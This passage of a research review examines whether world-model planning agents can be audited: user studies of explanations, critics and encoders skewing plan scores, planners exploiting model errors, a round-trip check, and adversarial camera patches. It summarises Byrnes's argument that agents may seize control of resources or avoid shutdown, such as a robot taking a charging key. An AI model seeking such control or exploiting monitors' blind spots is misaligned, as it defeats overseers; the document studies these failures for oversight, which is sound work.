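A correct readout is useful only if people can interpret it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 people recruited online. The explanations came from a "reverse world model", which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. If a user expected the agent to do something else, the model can generate a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to do it.

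Participants watched videos of an agent in a simple game world trying to make coffee from a fictional recipe. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or obstructed an object, which made the agent fail or work inefficiently. The 33 people in the control group saw the video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the other group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

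| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups. All the differences were statistically significant, although the test for all scenarios together treated each person's four answers as if they came from four different people. The group with explanations also reported more satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001). Both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario.

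The benefit is large, but much of it has a simple explanation. Singh and colleagues trained each agent on a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The reverse model learned from the same experience, so its pictures probably showed the original layout, and participants could find the change by comparing two images. An ordinary picture of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but the control group didn't get one. The task also asked what had changed in the world, not what the agent would do next or what it was trying to achieve, which an overseer would need to know. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because participants had just watched the agent go wrong four times.

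Both groups saw the same DreamerV3 agents, which act through a policy trained in imagination, so the study compares two ways of explaining one design and doesn't include a planner. The probing studies by Zhang, Hegde and colleagues, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure what a regression can extract from a network and involve no human readers. None of this work compares how well people understand a decision-time planner and a model-free policy of equal ability. A study that did so would match the two agents for success rate. It would give one group the planner's record and the other the best available probe readings from the policy, which can reveal plans even in model-free agents. It would then ask both groups what the robot would do if the vase were already broken.

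## Whether the plan and the written objective decide the action

A readable prediction explains an agent's action only if the agent acted on it. This requires that the plan cause the action and that the written objective account for why that plan scored best. How much the plan causes the action depends on how much of the choice the agent leaves to search.

### Search over action sequences

The plan and the written objective determine the action most directly in agents that choose by search alone. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built such an agent on DINOv2, an existing image network whose weights they left unchanged. As with LeWorldModel, people give the agent a picture of the goal. The agent plans with the cross-entropy method and scores each action sequence by ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between the world model's predicted final latent state and the latent state of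 the goal picture. It carries out the first few actions of the resulting plan, then replans.

The planner has no policy network to suggest actions and no critic to add to the score. Changing the predictions or the goal picture would change the ranking of the candidates, so the predictions cause the choice, although chance affects which candidates the planner draws. Replanning often changes the route, so the explanation for any action is in the most recent plan. In a task with two rooms joined by a door, the agent succeeded 96% of the time when it replanned and 74% when it carried out its first plan to the end.

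The decoder does not affect planning. Zhou and colleagues trained it separately, to help people see what the model predicts. When they also used the decoder's errors to train the world model, success on a block-pushing task fell from 92% to 80%. Because the planner compares the original vectors, an overseer who looks at the decoded pictures does not see exactly what the planner uses.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a similar planner for a robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. After its last round of sampling, this planner returns the mean of its distribution, which may not be one of the candidates it scored. If half of the best candidates passed a vase on the left and half on the right, the mean would hit it. More rounds of sampling should settle on one side, but an overseer can't assume that the log contains a score for the plan the robot carries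 out. To record one, engineers would have to run the mean through the world model and save the result.

### Tree search guided by a policy

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches a tree of possible futures, partly guided by a learned policy. One network turns observations into a latent state. A second predicts the next latent state and the reward for a proposed action. A third outputs a value and a policy for any latent state.

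Each simulation starts from the present, works its way down the tree, adds one new state, and passes that state's estimated value back up. At each step down, the search takes the action with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

This is a simplified form of the rule. Q(a) is the average result of trying action a so far, P(a) is the probability the policy assigns to a, N is the number of visits to the current state, n(a) is how many of those visits tried a, and c is a constant. After the simulations, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to n(a).

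The robot's policy might give the short route a probability of 0.9 and the long route 0.1, while the simulations give them values of 0.5 and 0.6, where higher is better. With c set to 1 and those values held constant, 50 simulations would split about 39 to 11 between the short and long routes, so the robot would break the vase with a probability of 0.78. With 800 simulations, the split would be about 240 to 560, and the robot would probably take the long route. The predicted outcomes are the same in both cases, but the policy's initial probabilities outweigh them only in the smaller search.

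The plan record for such an agent needs the policy's probabilities and the visit counts as well as the predicted values. Even then, it wouldn't explain why the policy's probability was 0.9. MuZero trains its policy to match the results of earlier searches, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as search and learning improving each other. The 0.9 might therefore summarise thousands of old searches that nobody saved.

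Search matters more in some games than in others. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the policy alone. More search helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations. In Go it helped much more. An overseer could identify the moves that search changed by comparing each final choice with the policy's top-ranked move. The agent would have made the remaining moves without search too, although a bad enough forecast might have led it to choose differently.

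### Policies trained in imagination

Dreamer 4, the latest agent in the Dreamer line, relies heavily on a world model but produces no plan that a person could read. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its three training phases. First, the world model learns from video. Next, two small networks attached to it learn to predict the actions and rewards in recorded play. Finally, the policy trains in futures that the world model generates, and the reward network and a critic score the results. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

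The design keeps prediction and choice fairly separate. Hafner and colleagues freeze the main network in the last phase and stop the world model from reading the task, so that only actions can directly influence its predictions. This answers part of Vendrov's worry that forecasts could turn into hidden choices. But the trained policy still acts without comparing possible futures.

*Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that first chooses a type of action and then fills in the details. During training, the world model simulates one step of every type of action from each imagined state, and the critic estimates the value of each result. An overseer would want to read that comparison, but none of it runs once the agent is deployed.

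Hafner and colleagues decode the imagined futures from training into video, so people can see what sort of behaviour earned reward, though not what the policy learned from it. Dreamer 4's training also discards some of the information about reasons, because it uses only whether a result was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Breaking a vase could therefore change the policy equally whether the penalty was 5 or 500.

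LeCun's own proposal to copy plans into a fast policy (his Mode-1) has the same result, and there is a strong incentive to do it because planning is slow. DINO-WM needed 53 seconds to produce a plan from ten rounds of 100 candidates. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC and about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates images. The copied policy learns to reproduce the planner's actions without comparing candidate plans. If the vase stood on the right in every training room, a policy that had learned "avoid the vase" and one that had learned "go left" would behave identically in those rooms.

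### How much planning contributes

Few agents will keep planning when they act unless it improves their performance. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how planning affects performance by removing search from parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They set a random policy's score at 0% and the full agent's at 100%.

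| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead in learning) | 46.7% |
| Computing the targets that the policy learns from | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a separate comparison that left out Go, switching off search after training lowered scores by 7.4 percentage points. Search after training helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Raising the number of simulations to 625 made the median score slightly worse than at the normal setting. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that it might make sense to avoid search after training in many standard environments. Doing so would also remove the plan record.

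They tested agents mostly in situations the agents had trained for, and later work has found larger benefits in other situations. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind DINO-WM, describes a planner that handles long navigation and manipulation tasks at two levels. One model proposes nearby states that the agent could reach, and another works out the actions that lead there. This planner did 38.5% better than the best competing policies and diffusion-based planners, and 135% better than planning with a single-level world model, with the largest gains in unfamiliar layouts. So planning can be well worth the extra computation, but a world model and a search procedure alone don't guarantee that.

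*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that operate a desktop computer with the help of tutorials. In one set-up, the agent considers three candidate actions, a world model simulates each of them three times, and another call to the same model scores the simulations. Simulation may add little because the tutorial already lists steps that work. On this evidence, planning helps most when the agent has no ready answer, which is also when an overseer would most want a record of the plan.

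### What the critic adds to the score

When the plan does cause the action, the next thing to explain is its score. For a plan that the agent simulates for H steps, the total cost is

J = W(s₁) + W(s₂) + … + W(s_H) + V(s_H)

W is the written cost of each predicted state, and V is the critic's estimate of all later written costs. If the critic is accurate, V represents the rest of the written objective, so including it doesn't make the explanation less accurate.

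In the next case, the robot has a critic with two faults. The critic has never learned about the vase, so on the short route it counts only the remaining steps. It also adds 2 to its estimate for the long route until the robot reaches the dock, because the robot often got stuck near the dock in training. The correct totals are still 11 for the short route and 10 for the long one.

| Steps simulated | Short route: written + critic | Long route: written + critic | Choice |
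|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Short |
| 6 | 11 + 0 = 11 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Short |
| 10 | 11 + 0 = 11 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Long |

With four simulated steps, the written costs are equal, so the critic's estimates alone determine the choice. With six, the simulation includes the breakage and the written costs favour the long route by 5, but the critic's estimates favour the short route by 6. The robot would therefore break the vase, even though the log would show the predicted breakage and the full penalty for it. The critic's estimates change which plan ranks first whenever they favour one plan by more than the written costs favour the other. With ten steps, both routes reach the dock within the simulation, so the written objective alone determines the choice.

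Many tasks are too long for a planner to simulate to the end. Dreamer 4, for example, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. If a planner used the same discount, looked 15 steps ahead and expected equal rewards at every step, those 15 steps would contribute 1 − 0.997¹⁵, or about 4%, of the total discounted reward. The critic's estimate of later rewards would make up the other 96%. The critic could have less influence than that on the choice between two plans, since they may differ mainly in their first few steps.

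Hamrick and colleagues found a case where a critic's errors made an agent perform much worse. They gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator and made them search breadth first, so the critic was the only learned component used to choose an action. In Sokoban, an agent with five simulations tries each of its five actions once and takes the one with the best estimated value. It performed substantially worse than the policy alone without search. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the critic is least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. MuZero's normal search hides this weakness because the policy guides the search away from those actions.

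An overseer can check a critic by comparing its estimates with the written costs that the agent later incurs, but only for plans the agent carries out. Engineers could also train a separate critic for each written cost, which LeCun's formula allows. In the four-step case, the log would then show an estimate of 2 for steps and 0 for breakages on a route that leads to a vase, and an overseer could easily question that zero. MuZero and Dreamer 4, however, predict the reward itself with a learned network, so in those agents W is also an estimate.

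### Goal pictures

DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel score plans only by distance to the goal picture, so they need no critic. Newer robot planners do the same, including *RoboJEPA* (2026) and the one in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026). People choose the picture, but the encoder determines how much each difference from it affects the score.

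The goal might be a picture of the robot at its dock beside an intact vase. In this encoder's embedding, each metre of distance from the dock changes one number by 3, and a broken vase changes another by 0.5. A plan that ends at the dock with the vase broken has a squared distance from the goal of 0.5² = 0.25. A plan that ends 20 cm short of the dock with the vase intact has a squared distance of 0.6² = 0.36. The robot would therefore break the vase to get 20 cm closer, a trade-off nobody would have written down. The score also leaves out anything that has no effect on the final state, such as waking the dog on the way.

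An overseer could investigate the trade-off by editing the goal picture to show a broken vase and letting the agent plan again. If the route stays the same, the vase probably did not affect the choice. The test works only if the encoder handles the edited picture sensibly.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) reports that planners of this type have produced promising but still limited results. According to *VJEPA* (2026), that paper's remedy is to train the latent space so that distances approximate a value function for reaching the goal. This makes the search easier, because a dock on the other side of a wall may look close in a picture even though the robot has a long way to travel. But the distance is then itself a critic, and the score no longer contains a separate written part that an overseer could compare with the distance.

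### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

LeCun's architecture has a separate written part, the intrinsic cost. Byrnes's 2023 critique of the proposal is mainly about safety, but it also gives reasons to doubt that the intrinsic cost would explain the agent's actions.

Byrnes first argues that hard-wired drives can give an agent reasons to seek control. If an agent is penalized for a low battery and foresees that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to gain control of its own power supply. Penalties for pain and boredom have similar consequences. Byrnes argues that deleting these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and almost any ambitious aim, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the agent well would not be enough either, because people who respond to kindness with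 kindness have drives besides hunger and curiosity that engineers don't know how to build.

A list of costs is therefore an incomplete guide to an agent's intentions. A robot with a cost for a low battery might take the charging cupboard's key. By the definition of an intended outcome, it would intend to have the key, although none of its written costs involves keys. The record shows what the key is for only if the planner simulates far enough ahead to include the next recharge. Otherwise, it shows only that the critic assigns a low cost to having the key.

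The second argument is about the drives meant to make the agent kind. LeCun describes them only briefly, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes points out that the network might give an excellent score to a scene where people strapped to beds on a heroin drip keep thanking the AI. Freezing the network stops it from changing, but this part of the intrinsic cost is still learned rather than written by engineers.

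The scorer has to generalise from the rated frames to everything the agent may later encounter, and the critic from past costs to plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both tasks are harder than usual because the planner looks for whatever scores well, including situations that score well by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that likes watching films of happy people begins to make its own, and discovers that the scorer mistakenly gives extremely high ratings to certain visual textures. In another, an AI that can invent new technology searches a vast range of plans and picks out those whose cost the critic underestimates.

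Several commenters tried to repair the scheme. One noted that the intrinsic cost would read latent states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the scorer's errors, but thought it could make labelling harder. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the correct label may depend on which of these the latent state emphasises. Another commenter suggested a network that predicts how a typical human would feel. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict video can't do this without further training on labelled examples, which brings back the problem of generalisation. A third wanted the agent to predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and not manipulated. Byrnes accepted that improving on LeCun's wording was easy, but maintained that nobody had yet proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason for confidence. He sees some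 promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but expects the obvious versions to stop an agent from learning or inventing anything.

The argument is strongest for an agent with a huge range of options. A robot choosing between two routes has little chance to find a scorer's mistakes. Byrnes also notes that if people could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could check the agent's motivations directly, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. The probing studies in the previous section focused on world models, so they provide little evidence about whether people could do this.

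### Leventov's changes to the architecture

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes two additions to LeCun's architecture, which it calls H-JEPA. The first is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much of a plan's score comes from social costs and how much from practical ones such as energy and resources. The normal balance depends on the situation. Practical costs should dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, while social costs should usually dominate its plan for the day. If the score of a day's plan came almost entirely from saving battery power, the controller would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

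This would automate part of auditing a plan record, but only if the agent had a separate critic for each cost. Leventov accepts that the controller might fail unexpectedly or the agent might tamper with it, but says other practical approaches to alignment also lack guarantees.

The second addition is a set of critic components that would judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in fields such as ethics, science and game theory. Leventov hopes that an agent which shared people's standards of reasoning would extend ideas like "happiness" to new situations as people do. He admits that people disagree about these standards, that the work would be enormous, and that a network might not be able to learn such disciplines by imitation. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered. The new components would also be learned, so they would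 increase the part of the score that people hadn't specified.

### Which designs pass

| Design | Does a plan cause the action? | Does the written objective explain the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Search with written costs, simulated to the end of the task | Yes | Yes |
| Search with written costs and a critic, as in LeCun's Mode-2 | Yes | Only if the critic's errors are too small to change the ranking |
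| DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | Partly: people choose the picture, and the encoder weighs the differences |
| MuZero | Partly: the policy guides the search and can outweigh its results | Only through a learned reward predictor and critic |
| Dreamer 4, and policies copied from a planner | No | There is no plan to explain |

The plan and the written objective fully decide the action only in the first design, which suits tasks short enough to simulate to the end. In the second, they can decide some actions but not others. An overseer who logs the written costs and the critic's estimates separately can tell when the critic changed the ranking and send those decisions for closer inspection.

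## Whether searching against a model spoils its predictions

Even when the plan and the written objective fully determine an agent's action, the predicted outcome may be wrong. Searching doesn't change the world model, but it determines which predictions the agent acts on, and it tends to pick those that make a plan look better than it is.

### The selection effect

In the vase example, the short route has a true cost of 11 and the long route 10. The robot can drive the short route in many slightly different ways, all of which break the vase. Suppose the world model predicts the breakage for 99% of them and misses it for the other 1%. A plan with a missed breakage has a predicted cost of 6, so the planner chooses it over the long route. If the planner considers one version of the short route, it has a 1% chance of making this mistake. The chance is about 10% with 10 versions, 63% with 100,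 and over 99% with 500. With 500 versions, the robot breaks the vase on almost every trip even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed, and each time the plan record shows an intact vase.

These figures assume that the model's errors are independent. Similar plans often share errors, so the risk would probably grow more slowly in practice. But the cross-entropy method samples around its best candidates, so once it finds an overrated plan, it then finds similar ones.

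Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the 2006 paper that introduced the idea. Three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.5. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A planner is therefore most at risk when the model's errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

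The effect also occurs well outside robotics. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported the benefits of a decision rule learned from data. All but two estimated the benefits with a model fitted to data, which tends to exaggerate them. An overseer who judges a plan by the predictions of the model that selected it makes the same mistake.

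### What happens when a planner searches for longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning to fooling an image classifier. They adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, although it looked nothing like a cat. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. An adversarial plan is one that the world model predicts will succeed but that fails when the agent carries it out. An ordinary search can produce such a plan without an attacker.

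The main experiments used released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, which score a plan by how close its predicted final state is to a goal picture. They tested DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, which involves moving through a door between two rooms. They tested LeWorldModel on 200 problems from TwoRoom, a similar task, and 200 from Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models predicted one latent state per block. The planner ran the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations, each time sampling 300 action sequences and fitting its distribution to the 30 with the lowest predicted costs. Its plan was the mean of that distribution.

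Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds with replanning, which can hide the failures of a single search. Tian and colleagues instead took the plan from each iteration of the search and ran it in a simulator from the original starting point. They could then compare each plan's actual cost with the cost the model predicted.

On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, the success rate was 0.28. It fell slightly on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. In every problem where the researchers could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

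They also measured how the search came to depend on the model's errors. On Wall, they ran 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

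To see how common the problem was, Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. They added a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages sampled action sequences and gives more weight to those with low predicted costs. For each combination, they counted how many problems the plan from at least one iteration solved, and how many of those the final plan failed to solve.

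| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
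| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |

The other six combinations lost at most 8%, and two lost nothing, so searching against a learned model can be harmless. These results give no simple rule for when it will be, since DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on two other tasks.

The high figures for DINO-WM on Wall come from an error in the stored positions. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half of each action's effect on position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the share of solved problems that it lost fell from 52% to 5%. Four of the seven combinations in the table are on Wall, so the table may overstate how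 bad the problem usually is. But planners also lost many problems on Reacher and Cube, and the error on Wall would have been hard to notice because the model's accuracy on held-out data looked normal.

Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the share lost on Wall from 52% to 37% but made no difference on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

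### Failing plans look like sound ones

For an auditor, the most important result is that the model's own predictions hardly distinguish adversarial plans from sound ones. On problems that the search had already solved, Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could predict which later plans would fail. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

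| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted final state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predictions, and they do poorly because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look right. In nearly every adversarial plan, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. A decoder might show the robot at the dock beside an intact vase whether or not the plan was sound. Penalising unfamiliar predictions, which is related to a remedy Byrnes considered, would miss most of these plans.

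*Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports a similar gap. The planner's cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when the researchers applied it to the images the simulator actually reached, but only 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions of those images. The problem was therefore inaccurate predictions rather than the cost itself.

As in the loose rug example, the record of an adversarial plan can still show what the robot is trying to do, but an overseer can't rely on it to tell whether the plan will work.

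### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also developed a way to steer the search away from adversarial plans. It relies on an inverse-dynamics network, which does the opposite of a world model: it takes two consecutive states and estimates the action that connects them. The researchers trained a small one on recorded data. During planning, the check works like this:

1. The world model predicts the states that a candidate plan would lead to.
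2. For each block of five actions, the inverse-dynamics network looks at the predicted states before and after the block and estimates the sum of the actions.
3. The check squares the difference between this estimate and the sum of the planned actions, then averages the result over the blocks.
4. The planner multiplies the average by a weight, adds it to the predicted cost, and ranks the candidates by the total.

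The check uses sums because two states don't determine the individual actions between them. Moving one step and then waiting can lead to the same place as waiting and then moving one step. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96, but a version trained to predict individual actions scored −0.04, no better than guessing the average.

Suppose the robot's model underestimates how far large movements will carry it. A plan for the short route includes movements that add up to 10, but the model predicts only the distance the robot normally covers with movements adding up to 5. It therefore predicts that the robot will turn just before the vase, for a total cost of 6. The check squares the difference, (10 − 5)² = 25, and multiplies it by a weight of 0.2, which adds 5 to the predicted cost and raises it to 11. If the long route's movements match its predicted states, its cost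 stays at 10 and the robot takes that route.

The check raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 and on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, the rate rose from 0.56 to 0.94. On Wall, stopping the ordinary search at its best iteration gave a success rate of only 0.56, and penalising disagreement among five versions of the world model gave 0.61. The check needed no changes to the world model and increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1% on the two models timed.

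This check is promising for planners but has limits for auditors. It only has to rank sound candidates above adversarial ones for the same problem, and Tian and colleagues don't show that it can classify a single plan as safe or unsafe. It also tests only whether the predicted movement matches the planned actions, so it could miss errors about other consequences. For example, the model might correctly predict that the arm will hit the vase but wrongly predict that the vase will survive.

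How much the check helps also depends on the task and on how hard the planner searches. On Reacher, where the effects of actions don't simply add up, the check raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. It brought no significant gain for planners that were already sound, and it lowered JEPA-WM's success on a block-pushing task from 0.67 to 0.52. On Wall, doubling the number of search iterations lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, so a longer search may find errors that the check misses.

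An auditor can find out whether a planner needs the check by running its plan after every iteration and counting the problems it solves at one iteration but fails at a later one. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems. The test requires a simulator or a place where failures are harmless, and it measures how often the planner fails but can't show whether the next plan will fail.

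### When more search helps

Planners can also fail because they search too little. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned world model with the true simulator and left the rest of the planner unchanged. Performance barely improved, and on one task it got worse. The remaining failures occurred because the planner hadn't found a good plan, not because the model had made a bad prediction.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that wider search and more frequent replanning both raised success rates. With a small search budget, an agent in a maze succeeded 89.6% of the time when it replanned and 61.8% when it followed a single plan. Replanning helps because each new observation corrects the starting state, so errors have less time to build up. Replanning also helped in Tian and colleagues' experiments. On Wall, the ordinary planner reached 0.88 when it could make a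 second plan and stopped each search after 10 iterations, nearly the 0.89 it reached with the check.

*Search or Scoring?* suggests a way to reconcile these results. When the model's errors are small, the planner fails mainly because it never samples the right action, so a wider search helps. When they are large, the planner picks the actions the model overrates most, and a wider search makes this worse. Two world models trained on real robot data failed in the second way when researchers tested them in a simulated kitchen. An overseer therefore can't assume a planner is safer, or more dangerous, just because it searches more.

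### Comparing predictions with what happened

Advocates of world models can reasonably reply that people can compare even a wrong prediction with what happened. If the model predicted an intact vase on 200 trips and the vase broke on 20 of them, an overseer would know to be cautious about the next such prediction. A bare policy outputs only an action, such as "left", without predicting what will happen to the vase, and a value function predicts only total reward.

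Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, describe this comparison as the distance between the predicted next state and the observed one:

e = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖

They cite experiments by Domberg and Schildbach, who used such differences to detect altered dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. This is an advantage of having a world model, although an agent that detects an anomaly may still fail to recover from it.

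The comparison is possible only after the agent has acted, but that may still be early enough. On Wall, the agent moved further than the model predicted, so a comparison after the first block of five actions could have revealed the problem with 20 actions left. But if the robot breaks the vase in the first block, the comparison comes too late to prevent the damage.

Wang and colleagues point out that even after the agent has acted, a large difference between the prediction and the observation doesn't identify its cause, which could be a bad model, a faulty sensor, a change in the environment or an attack. A small difference doesn't prove that the agent is safe either. If the robot has turned its camera towards a photograph of an intact vase, the prediction and the observation will match.

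The agent also never finds out what would have happened under the plans it rejected. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot would break a lamp on the long route, and the robot therefore always takes the short one, it will never observe anything that contradicts the prediction.

An agent's track record should also come from plans it selected using as much search as it uses now. In the example at the start of this section, the model was right about 99% of the short-route plans but wrong about nearly every one that the planner chose from 500 candidates. A record from when the planner considered only 10 candidates would overstate the model's accuracy on plans chosen from 500.

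Wang and colleagues recommend checking predictions before the agent acts by running the same candidate plans through both the world model and an independent simulator. People can then measure how much worse the model's choice is than the best available plan. If the robot chose the short route at a true cost of 11 when the long one cost 10, the difference would be 1. The check also covers rejected plans, but it works only if the simulator doesn't share the world model's errors. Wang and colleagues don't present it as an established method.

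### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can look for a world model's errors on purpose. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) designed small patches that, added to an agent's camera image, change the ranking of its imagined futures. The attacker needs full access to the agent's networks to design a patch but doesn't change them. In three simulated control tasks, the patches reduced the rewards of TD-MPC2, a decision-time planner, by 92% to nearly 100%. Random patches reduced them by 2% to 51%.

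The plan record might not reveal such an attack, because the agent would still choose the plan with the best score. But the experiments don't show that planners are more vulnerable than policies. The patches also harmed DreamerV3, which acts through a policy trained in imagination, and on Atari games random patches harmed it nearly as much as designed ones. Wang and colleagues add that a patch can distort the agent's estimate of the current state as well as its ranking of plans, so the ranking may not be the only cause of the failures.

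*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict text, which an agent that operates a computer could use to vet a command before running it. People can read these predictions without a decoder or probe, so they are a useful test of whether readable predictions are also reliable.

The researchers wrote descriptions of seven kinds of difficult script and used a language model to generate 100 scripts of each kind. They compared two world models' predictions with the results of running the scripts in an isolated environment. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted whether a script would report success or an error 91% of the time, but predicted its exact output only 48% of the time. Meta's Code World Model scored 77% and 23%.

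Both models were biased towards predicting success. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates success or failure, for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory and 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. In a separate test of running times, both models' estimates were too low in 95% of cases. An overseer who relied on the models would therefore tend to miss the failures that vetting is supposed to catch.

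Better training could fix only some of these errors. No program can predict the running time of every other program, and a world model can't determine the current state of a network it has no access to. However, misleading instructions hidden in the scripts had little effect on Qwen-AgentWorld, although this attack often works on ordinary language models.

The scripts were deliberately hard, so the results are weak evidence of how often such models fail on everyday commands. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on a world model. They recommend treating the world model as untrusted and limiting what the agent can do on the real system, whatever the model predicts.

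### How strong the evidence is

Wang and colleagues sort results by whether they concern a model's predictions, a planner's choices, an agent's behaviour or its long-term operation. They find direct evidence, mainly from studies of agents that learn from recorded data, that optimisation exposes agents to a model's errors. They caution that this evidence doesn't show the world model caused every later failure, since the cost function or the controls could also be the cause.

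The survey's search for evidence ended in September 2026, before Tian and colleagues' study appeared. By the survey's standards, that study is direct evidence about behaviour, because the researchers ran the plans and compared the results with the model's predictions. But they ran the plans only in simulators, on short tasks where failure meant missing a goal, not harming anyone.

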